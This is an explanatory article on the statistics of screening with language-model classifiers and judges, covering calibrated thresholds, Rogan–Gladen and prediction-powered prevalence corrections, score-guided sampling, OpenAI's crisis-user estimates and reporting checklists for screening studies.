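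The tuned thresholds look worse than they should. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance to explain a 4.0% false positive rate against a 1% target. The ordinary method probably set the threshold at the 99th percentile score and flagged every email tied with it. Accounting for ties would give much of the benefit of conformal prediction.

### When the population changes

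If only prevalence changes, separate limits for each class keep their guarantee, because new positives still look like the calibration positives. The guarantee for a single limit no longer holds, and neither does any guarantee about predictive values.

If the positives or negatives themselves change, the guarantee fails for that class. Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on those from another public collection. It flagged 2.1% of them, about twice the 1% limit. They recommend recalibrating after any change to the model or the prompt, since either can change the scores. The calibration records can also be unrepresentative from the start, as positives taken from incident reports often are.

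The guarantee also holds only relative to the labels in the calibration set, which may be wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* examines this for models that write database queries, where a lenient automatic check can supply the labels. Wrong labels do the most damage when the class is rare. If labellers wrongly marked 0.5% of the negatives in the running example as positive, 426 of the 1,495 records labelled positive would have the lowest score, 0.05, and 396 of those would be negative. To cover 95% of the labelled positives, the team would have to flag all 100,000 records.

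## How common is the thing being screened for?

Sometimes a team needs to know how many cases there are more than which records they are in. A platform may want to know what share of its messages break the rules, or a police force may want to know how many incident logs mention drug misuse. The obvious estimate is the share of records that the model flags, which is called the apparent prevalence. In the running example, the model flags 5,850 of 100,000 records, so the apparent prevalence is 5.85%, although the true prevalence is 1%.

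Screening more records doesn't correct the estimate of how common the cases are, because the model's false flags outnumber its misses by 4,850 in every 100,000 records. The usual 95% confidence interval for the share flagged in 100,000 records would run from 5.7% to 6.0%, which is narrow but far above the true share of cases.

### Correcting the count

If a team knows the model's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the flags. With p for the apparent prevalence and π for the true one,

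p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator is the share of records the model flags minus the share it would flag if there were no positives. The denominator is how much the flagged share would grow if prevalence went from 0% to 100%. In the running example, the estimated prevalence is (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 1%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It can change a finding a great deal. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, used it to lower the estimated share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0%. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) made a similar correction by simulation for 2,977 British police logs, which lowered its estimate of the share with signs of substance misuse from 12.8% to 5.0%.

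Both corrections treat the human labels as the truth. In *AraCrypto-ML*, the corrected share of educational posts was 12.7% with one annotator's labels as the reference and 24.0% with the other's.

### Small errors in specificity

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of specificity. The model in the running example has a true specificity of 95%, but a team might measure it slightly wrong.

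| Specificity the team assumes | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 94.0% | −0.2% |
| 94.5% | 0.4% |
| 95.0% | 1.0% |
| 95.5% | 1.6% |
| 96.0% | 2.2% |

An error of half a percentage point in specificity changes the estimate by more than half, and an error of a full point can make it negative. An error in sensitivity matters much less. If sensitivity is 90% but the team assumes 80%, the estimate would be 1.1%, and if the team assumes 100%, it would be 0.9%.

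Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these errors enter the confidence interval. Their subject is the language-model judge, a model that marks another model's answers as right or wrong. The share it marks right is an apparent prevalence too, so the same formulas apply. If the model screens n records, and people have labelled n₀ negatives and n₁ positives to measure its error rates, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

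[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The three terms are the uncertainty in the flagged share, in specificity and in sensitivity. When positives are rare, π² is tiny and (1 − π)² is almost 1, so the specificity term contributes most of the variance. If a team labels 1,000 random records from the running example, about 990 of them negative, specificity accounts for 97% of the variance and the 95% interval is 1% plus or minus 1.6 points. The denominator widens the interval further when the model is weak. It multiplies the variance by 1.4 when Se + Sp − 1 is 0.85, and would multiply it by 25 at 0.2.

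The team would need about 7,300 labelled negatives to estimate specificity to within half a percentage point. Its prevalence estimate would then be accurate to within about 0.6 points. It could get the same accuracy without a model by labelling 1,000 random records and counting the positives.

With only a few labels, the corrected estimate can also fall below zero, as it did in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026). The study measured how often four language models recommended titles that weren't in a catalogue, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. For films, the judge marked 0.6% to 2.7% of titles as missing, depending on the recommender, and the correction made three of the four rates negative. Ravikumar attributes this to the labelled sample, which contained only three titles that were truly missing. The published figures suggest another cause, which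 is that the judge wrongly flagged one of the 40 labelled titles that were in the catalogue. That one error sets the estimated false positive rate at 2.5%, higher than three of the four measured rates.

Some researchers replace a negative prevalence estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when GPT-5.4 judges fewer than 3.2% of pairs of review comments to be similar, because the model's false positive rate is 3.2%. That rate comes from 3 errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The study accounts for this uncertainty by redrawing sensitivity and specificity 10,000 times and repeating the correction each time. The resulting interval is informative even when the estimate is zero, though the zero should not be taken literally.

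### Correcting with a random labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, is a method from 2023 that needs neither sensitivity nor specificity. People label a random sample of the collection, and the team measures how far the model's count is off in that sample. It then subtracts the same error from the count for the whole collection:

estimate = share flagged in the collection − (share flagged in the sample − share positive in the sample)

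Suppose that a model flags 5.85% of all records. In a sample of 1,000 records, it flags 58, but only 10 of the 1,000 are positive. The model overcounts by 4.8 percentage points in the sample, so the estimated prevalence is 5.85% − 4.8% = 1.05%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the model only for an adjustment:

estimate = share positive in the sample + λ × (share flagged in the collection − share flagged in the sample)

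Setting λ to 1 gives plain prediction-powered inference (PPI), and setting it to 0 ignores the model's output. The best value in the running example is about 0.15, close to the positive predictive value, because a sample that happens to contain 100 too few flagged records probably contains only about 15 too few positives.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods. The table applies them to the running example's model, with 100,000 screened records and 1,000 randomly chosen records with labels. Each figure is the margin of error, in percentage points either side of the estimate.

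| Method | 1% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.62 | 3.10 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.61 | 1.95 |
| Plain PPI | 1.37 | 1.72 |
| PPI++ | 0.58 | 1.65 |

At 50% prevalence, Rogan–Gladen, plain PPI and PPI++ all beat human labels alone. At 1%, Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI more than double the margin of error compared with human labels alone, and PPI++ cuts it by only 7%.

Chen and colleagues prove that with large random samples Rogan–Gladen never gives a narrower interval than plain PPI, and that for yes-or-no labels no method beats a well-tuned PPI++. According to *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), plain PPI does worse than human labels alone when the difference between the human and model labels varies more than the human labels do. For a rare class, that happens roughly when the model makes more errors than there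 are positives, as in the running example, which has 5,050 errors and 1,000 positives.

The gain from PPI++ depends on the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. For yes-or-no labels, that correlation is the Matthews correlation coefficient. In the running example, its square is 0.72 at 50% prevalence and 0.13 at 1%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that at a squared correlation of 0.70, 65 human reviews and 2,000 model ratings can replace about 200 human reviews. By the same formula, the running example's model would reduce the number of human labels needed at 1% prevalence from 1,000 to about 870.

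*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the model's labels and human labels, which makes each human label as useful as about 1.5 without the model. At 1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, reaching 0.4 requires a false positive rate of about 1.1% or lower. The Rogan–Gladen estimator needs a rate below about 0.7% just to beat human labels alone, according to the condition Lee and colleagues derive.

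Current judges are often too inaccurate to improve on human labels alone, even on balanced tasks. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. For all seven, human labels alone would have been more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the correction to help on an easier benchmark. Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes and labelled a random 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons. Their 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. The standard formula for 41 to 49 human labels alone gives a width of about 23 to 26 points, so even the best correction gained nothing with judges this weak and samples this small.

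A team needs a wider interval if it recalculates the interval as labels arrive and stops when the result looks decisive. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated this in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recalculating intervals after each of 3,000 cases. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 54% of runs, compared with 99.5% for intervals designed for repeated checks.

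### When can a team reuse a correction?

With Rogan–Gladen, a team can measure sensitivity and specificity once and use them to correct next month's count as well, because they depend on the model and the kinds of record. The table of margins doesn't show this advantage. PPI instead uses the model's average error, which changes with prevalence.

Suppose prevalence in the running example doubles to 2%, and the model now flags 6.7% of records. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 2%, the correct figure. Plain PPI with last month's labels gives 1.85%. PPI++ gives 1.13%, because it relies mostly on the old human labels and so barely reflects the doubling in positives. Lee and colleagues also found that only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased in simulations where the share of correct answers differed between the labelled and unlabelled data.

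*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ can be safely reused when prevalence changes, but only if λ is set to 1 / (Se + Sp − 1). PPI++ then becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator, with the same wide interval.

Reuse also requires the error rates to stay the same, and in practice they may not. Ameur and colleagues work out exactly how far off a reused correction will be:

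bias = [π × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − π) × (change in specificity)] / (Se + Sp − 1)

where the changes run from the old records to the new ones and the denominator uses the old rates. If specificity in the running example slips from 95% to 94.5%, the estimate rises by 0.58 points, from 1% to 1.58%. A platform would see a 58% increase in harmful messages that never happened.

Changes much larger than half a point do occur. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of judges that grade web agents (models that carry out tasks in a browser), in which the judges' sensitivity was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of the transcripts and 18% to 48% on the longest. An agent that takes more steps would therefore look worse than it is. In a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, using a single correction for all of them was off by up to 24.5 points. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6%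 of the time, and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts.

These errors can be worst when comparing models. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. In the raw verdicts of two judges, Gemma was about 12 points behind. After a shared Rogan–Gladen correction, it was 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. The judges barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with Se + Sp − 1 at 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 points.

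The choice of method depends on what is likely to change. If only prevalence changes, an existing Rogan–Gladen correction still works. If the records change, that correction fails, and so do methods that estimate prevalence without labels, such as expectation-maximisation. When the records may have changed, the team needs new random labels, and PPI++ makes better use of them than Rogan–Gladen does. In the four-agent benchmark, randomly chosen human labels kept the bias below 0.3 points.

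### When the model flags nothing

A correction applied to a screen's flags cannot work if the screen flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate meant to stop faulty versions of the agent flagged none of the 100 test conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as items that appeared in the cart without being ordered.

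If a gate flags nothing, the apparent prevalence is zero and the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is Sp − 1, which is zero when specificity is perfect and negative otherwise. With perfect specificity, the estimate is zero for any positive sensitivity and undefined (0/0) if sensitivity is also zero. The result is therefore the same whether the agent has no faults or the gate can't detect them.

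The cause here was mostly bad engineering. A language model scored each conversation, but the gate ignored the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and none of these notes caused a conversation to fail. It had only three complaint categories, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about orders and carts under "brand voice". A team could have estimated the defect rate from the notes by having people check random samples of conversations with and without them.

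Correcting the flag rate is nearly as hard when a gate flags very little. Zhang and colleagues consider a gate that flags 10% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 20%. The true rate would be 50% if the gate's specificity were 100% and 33% if it were 95%, but nobody had measured it.

### Sampling guided by scores

Labeling a random sample of records is the safest way to estimate prevalence, but at 1% prevalence about 99 in 100 of those labels go to negatives. A team can make better use of its labels by using the model's scores to choose which records people label, if it knows each record's chance of selection and weights the labels to correct for it, as with an enriched test set.

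The table shows the best way to divide 1,000 labels among the running example's four groups. The ideal number for each group is proportional to its size times √(q(1 − q)), where q is the fraction of the group that is positive. In practice, a team would have to estimate q from a small first round of labeling.

| Score | Records | Labelled | Records each label stands for | Positives expected among the labels |
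|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,590 | 174 | 9 | 66 |
| 0.85 | 4,260 | 246 | 17 | 17 |
| 0.15 | 14,920 | 231 | 65 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 79,230 | 349 | 227 | 0.1 |

The sample contains about 84 positives, compared with ten in a random one. The margin of error falls from 0.62 to about 0.27 points, and a random sample would need about 5,000 labels to match that. The estimate is weakest for the bottom group, which contains 30 positives. About one sample in eight includes one of them, which adds 0.23 points to the estimate, and the rest miss all 30.

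Pinterest has used this approach daily for over a year. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) measure the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times its risk score, plus a small constant that gives low-scoring items some chance. A language model labels the selected items under a written policy, and the estimate weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. At the same labelling budget, samples guided by scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples guided by views alone.

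The risk model's score only determines which items are sampled. If it also served as the label, every violation the model misses would count as safe, and the reported prevalence would jump whenever engineers retrained the model or moved its threshold. When the score is used only for sampling, a worse score makes the estimate noisier but not biased. In a simulation where Dobi and colleagues badly degraded the scores, the interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate moved by at most 0.3% of its value.

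Sampling can also depend too heavily on the score. In the same simulation, using the score itself in the sampling weight cut the interval's width by 46%. Using the score's fourth power instead made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the score itself, because a few low-scoring items then had enormous weights in the estimate. This happened even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations.

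*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a correction that remains valid however biased the model's labels are, as long as every record has a known chance of being labelled by a human and that chance isn't close to zero. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) notes that social scientists often label only texts that contain certain keywords. This breaks the condition, because relevant texts without those words can never enter the sample.

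Pinterest's labels come from a language model, so false flags are again a problem. Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when its bias is nearly as large as the changes they want to detect. They measure the error rates on items drawn from the same weighted sample, because the content people see most may be harder to judge. For a policy with 0.1% prevalence, a tenth is 0.01%, and by the rule of three a team would need 30,000 labelled negatives without a false flag to show that the rate is that low.

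### How many ChatGPT users are in crisis?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is 700 and 1,500 in every million weekly users.

OpenAI warns in the announcement that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It explains in a footnote that achieving useful recall means accepting some false positives, but it doesn't report the detection system's precision or recall. It also gives no confidence intervals for the estimates and doesn't say whether it corrected them for false flags. The scores of 91% and 92% that it reports on difficult conversations measure how well ChatGPT responded, not how well the system found people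 in distress.

Here is what the true shares would be if the published ones are uncorrected counts of flagged users.

| False positive rate | 0.07% figure, 90% sensitivity | 0.07% figure, 50% sensitivity | 0.15% figure, 90% sensitivity | 0.15% figure, 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08% | 0.14% | 0.17% | 0.30% |
| 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.11% | 0.20% |
| 0.1% | below zero | below zero | 0.06% | 0.10% |

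A system that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would report 0.1% even if nobody were in crisis, which is two thirds of the suicide figure and more than the psychosis figure. If the psychosis figure of 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged, the false positive rate must be 0.07% or less. That means an excellent specificity of at least 99.93%, but every one of those flags could be false. The figures could also be too low, because a system that missed half the cases and made no false flags would report half the true share.

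To correct for such a false positive rate, OpenAI would need about 190,000 labelled users who are not in crisis, assuming the rate is 0.05% and must be known to within 0.01 percentage points. It would be easier to estimate precision from a sample of flagged users, and recall by also sampling the others, using their scores to guide the selection. The true share is then the flagged share × precision / recall. With a precision of 50% and a recall of 80%, the flagged share of 0.15% would become a true share of 0.09%.

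Counting users instead of messages also raises the rate of false flags, because any of a user's messages can be wrongly flagged. Suppose one flagged message is enough to count a user, a typical user sends 30 messages a week, and errors on different messages are independent. If the system wrongly flagged about one message in 43,000, false flags alone would reach 0.07% of users each week.

The definition of a case can matter as much as the error rates. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarises McBain and colleagues' study of 620,699 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public. A language model classified 0.21% of them as related to mental health when the definition required a real person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% when any mental health content counted.

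On 370 conversations labelled by people, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. At that specificity it would flag 5% of conversations even if none were about mental health, so the Rogan–Gladen correction turns 4.90% into slightly less than zero. The specificity must be higher for the narrow definition, which flagged only 0.21%. One possible explanation is that the labelled set contained unusually difficult negatives. The classifier's precision on that set was 67%, which with these error rates implies that about 10% of the 370 conversations were positive, far more than the narrow definition found in the collection. Error rates from such a set may be too high for ordinary conversations, so the 4.90% may be closer to the truth than the correction suggests.

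## What must a report contain for a reader to judge the model?

OpenAI's crisis figures are hard to interpret because the company published no error rates for the detection system behind them. Research papers on screening models often leave out similar information, even though their main purpose is to measure errors.

### What published studies leave out

Madeyski and colleagues checked 29 papers on language models that screen literature for systematic reviews. Only seven (24%) reported the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and four more gave enough figures for a reader to reconstruct them. Seventeen papers reported accuracy, and three (10%) reported the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Five papers claimed that a model saved work, but none of them accounted for the consequences of missing relevant papers. The percentages are rough because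 the 29 papers came from two earlier reviews and some informal searches, and one person extracted the data.

Readers of the other 18 papers can't decide for themselves how heavily to weigh a miss, or work out how many flags were wrong. Rounded percentages are a poor substitute for counts. Suppose a paper on the model in the running example reports 95.0% accuracy, 90.0% sensitivity and 95.0% specificity. Those figures are consistent with any prevalence up to 2%, so the positive predictive value could be as high as 27% or close to zero.

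Readers cannot judge a claim about saved work if it ignores missed cases. In the running example, reading only the flagged records saves about 2,330 of 2,470 hours. A program that flags nothing saves all 2,470, so it scores better on this measure even though it finds no cases. If each miss counts as much as reading 20 records, the model's net saving is 300 hours greater than the program's.

Sometimes the prevalence alone shows that a result is less impressive than it looks. In the 18-model test that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, the best model classified 4,329 of one review's 4,501 papers correctly, the same number as a program that rejected every paper.

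### Counts and prevalence

Counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives are the most useful results a paper can report. A reader can use them to calculate any measure at the paper's threshold, weigh misses and false alarms differently, or pool the results with other studies. If the model gives scores, the paper should also report the number of positives and negatives at each score. In the running example, these are eight numbers, which are enough to choose a new threshold, calculate AUROC and check calibration.

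Readers can also use counts to find problems that aren't visible in averages. Madeyski and colleagues found that two of the 24 reviews in a software engineering benchmark contained only relevant papers, so any model that included at least one paper had a precision of 100% on them. Those two reviews raised average precision by 0.05 and average F1 by 0.03. Another research team had rescaled MCC to run from 0 to 1, so guessing scored 0.5. ChatGPT's scores across five reviews were 0.64 to 0.77 on that scale and 0.28 to 0.53 on the usual one.

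The counts from a random sample show how common positives were in the test. A reader also needs the prevalence the team expects in use, because reweighting the counts to that prevalence gives the predictive values users will see. A team that doesn't know the prevalence in use can give predictive values for a range of prevalences. Clinical studies often neglect class imbalance. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* compared 28 studies with TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for medical prediction models, and only seven covered it.

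### Thresholds, unanswered cases and intervals

A report should give the threshold, the reason for choosing it, and the records that the team used to choose it. If those were also the test records, the published sensitivity is a best-case estimate. The reason matters because readers who weigh missed cases and false alarms differently will want different thresholds. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for choosing more extensive surgery, so a report on that model should cover the whole range.

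Only three of the 29 papers on literature screening reported how often the model gave no usable answer. With that number, a reader can put bounds on the results. Suppose a paper reports that a model found 900 of 1,000 positives, excluding 500 records that it didn't answer. If all 500 were positive, sensitivity would be 60% if they counted as misses, or 93% if a person reviewed them and identified them all correctly. If the paper also reported how many of the 500 were positive, a reader could calculate the sensitivity in each case.

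The most important interval is the one for sensitivity, and its width depends on the number of positives. Madeyski and colleagues suggest using a model only if the lower end of this interval is above a limit such as 80%. With a 95% interval and an 80% limit, a model that finds 54 of 60 positives just fails, while one that finds 63 of 70 passes, although both have a sensitivity of 90%.

Their advice on how to calculate the interval is less convincing. They reject the binomial formula because the abstracts in a review aren't independent of one another, and instead recommend drawing many subsamples from the labelled sample without replacement. But if the labelled sample was drawn at random from the collection, the binomial formula is justified, however alike the abstracts are. The width of the subsampling interval also depends on the size of the subsamples. If they are almost as large as the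 labelled sample, they give almost identical results and the interval shrinks towards zero. The width is about right only if each subsample is half the size of the labelled sample.

A benchmark should report each review separately, because a reader who wants to use the model on another review needs to know how much its results vary between reviews. A test on every paper in a finished review has no sampling error for that review, but it doesn't measure this variation.

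### The model, the prompt and a baseline

A report must give the exact model version, the prompt and the settings, because without them nobody can repeat the test or tell whether its results apply to the model now on sale. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. All of the studies named the model, but only 28% gave its exact version, 41% gave the full prompt and 23% reported how many times they put each question to the model.

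Suh and colleagues also compared studies from before and after July 2024, when a reporting checklist for such research first appeared online. The share that printed full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. The drop is weak evidence about the checklist's effect, because researchers had probably finished many of the later studies before they could have read it.

A reader can also use the model's version to look up when its training data ends. If a finished review was online before then, the model may have seen the list of included papers, which would make its sensitivity look too high. Only one of the 29 screening papers reported testing a model on reviews published after the model's release. Nine others avoided the problem by screening for new reviews.

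The report should also state the number of records per call, because putting 20 papers in one call changed up to 27% of a model's decisions in tests by Hida and colleagues. Suh and colleagues did not check for this item.

When labels exist, comparing the language model with a simple trained classifier, such as logistic regression on word counts, shows whether the language model is worth using. In five software engineering reviews that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, ChatGPT had a higher MCC than the best trained classifier in four. In the fifth, logistic regression had the higher MCC but missed 40% of the relevant papers, while ChatGPT missed 18%. ChatGPT flagged 387 papers in that review and logistic regression about 186, so the result doesn't show which ranks papers better. A fair test would compare them at the same number of flagged papers.

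### How the guidelines differ

Madeyski and colleagues wrote their recommendations for literature screening. Two medical guidelines cover related work. One is TRIPOD-LLM, set out in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025). It applies to any study that develops or tests a language model for healthcare. It has 19 main items, which a panel plans to review every three months.

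STARD is a reporting guideline for studies that compare a diagnostic test with a reference standard. More than 300 journals endorse it, according to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*. An extension for AI, STARD-AI, came out in September 2025, and EQUATOR Network lists it under *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* explains that STARD-AI keeps STARD's core and adds AI-specific items such as where the data came from, how people labelled it, and whether the model works fairly. Neither guideline was written for message moderation.

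The table compares what each asks for. The last column gives the items in STARD itself.

| Item | Madeyski and colleagues | TRIPOD-LLM | STARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four counts | Yes | No, only the numbers of cases and outcome events | Yes |
| Predictive values at the expected prevalence | No | No | No |
| How the team set the threshold | Only the highest acceptable share of misses, for models in use | Yes | Yes, and whether it was fixed in advance |
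| Unanswered cases | Yes, and count them as flags | No | Yes |
| Confidence intervals | Yes, for tests on samples | Not by name | Yes |
| Model version and prompt | Prompts, code and a statement on training data | Yes, with settings and dates | No specific item |
| Records per call | No | Not by name | No |
| Trained baseline | Where labels exist and the study is meant to guide practice | Any comparison with other models or people | No |
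| Cost of a miss | Yes, as a ratio | No | No |

TRIPOD-LLM covers the model most thoroughly and the results least, so a study could complete its checklist and still not give readers enough to calculate a positive predictive value. STARD covers the results better than the model because it predates language models. A team that screens patients with a language model would do best to follow both and add the two rows that none of the three guidelines covers.

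Van Calster and colleagues disagree with Madeyski and colleagues about which summary measures to report. Van Calster and colleagues recommend AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the scores for positives and negatives. They advise against accuracy, F1 and similar measures because these are improper at most thresholds, meaning a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with correct probabilities.

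In the running example, MCC is higher for the worse model. With calibrated scores and a threshold of 4.8%, the model flags 5,850 records and has an MCC of 0.36. If it wrongly gave the second group a 3% chance of being positive instead of 7%, it would flag only the top group. Its MCC would rise to 0.47, but its error total, counting each missed case as 20 false flags, would also rise, from 6,950 to 8,990. Weighted MCC, which Madeyski and colleagues prefer for choosing between models, ranks the two correctly at a weight of 20 (0.81 to 0.71). At their default weight of 10, it is still higher for flagging both groups (0.73 to 0.70), although flagging only the top group would give a lower error total when each missed case counts as 10 false flags (4,990 compared with 5,950).

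Net benefit is therefore the better choice for a model in use, and it needs only the counts and the threshold. The other figures that Van Calster and colleagues recommend need scores, which a model that answers only yes or no doesn't provide. The disagreement matters less if a paper reports its counts, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

Following a reporting checklist doesn't make a study sound. Gallifant and colleagues say that their checklist is not a tool for judging quality. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* points out that STARD-AI and similar guidelines cover how the reference labels were obtained, but not whether they are right. It cites a type of label used to test dental AI that had a sensitivity of only 27% when checked against tissue samples. A screening study could likewise describe its labellers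 in full without mentioning that they missed a third of the positives.

Authors will also follow only a limited number of checklists. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists at least 27 guidelines and related documents for medical AI and notes that STARD-AI's length may put authors off. Another checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, appeared in February 2026.

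### A full report in place of "95% accuracy"

If a paper reports only that the running example's model is 95% accurate, a reader who knows that prevalence is 1% can work out that the model made about 5,000 errors in 100,000 records and that at most 17% of its flags were right. The reader still can't tell whether the model found all of the positives or none of them.

The next table replaces that claim with a full report. Its details about the threshold, failed calls, model and baseline are invented to complete the example.

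| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | 900 true flags, 4,950 false flags, 100 misses, 94,050 negatives left unflagged |
| Prevalence | 1% in the test, 0.1% to 5% expected in use |
| Sensitivity | 90% (95% interval 88.0% to 91.7%) |
| Specificity | 95% (94.9% to 95.1%) |
| Accuracy | 94.95%, compared with 99% for flagging nothing |
| Positive predictive value | 1.8% at 0.1% prevalence, 8.3% at 0.5%, 15.4% at 1%, 48.6% at 5% |
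| Negative predictive value | 99.99% at 0.1% prevalence, 99.95% at 0.5%, 99.89% at 1%, 99.45% at 5% |
| Threshold | 0.85, fixed before the test on 10,000 other records, with a miss as bad as 20 false flags |
| Unanswered cases | 1,700 calls failed, and repeating them produced an answer every time |
| Model | Exact version, settings and dates of use, with the full prompt in an appendix and one record per call |
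| Baseline | Logistic regression trained on the same 10,000 records found 700 positives with 5,850 flags |

Different readers can now reach different conclusions. A platform where 0.1% of messages are harmful would have to read about 57 flagged messages to find one real case. For a review team with 10,000 labelled papers, the language model would find 200 more positives than the baseline for the same amount of reading.

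A reader can also use the counts to decide whether the model is worth using at this threshold. It finds 900 positives and raises 4,950 false flags, or 5.5 for each positive found. A reader who thinks a miss is less than 5.5 times as bad as a false flag would do better to flag nothing.
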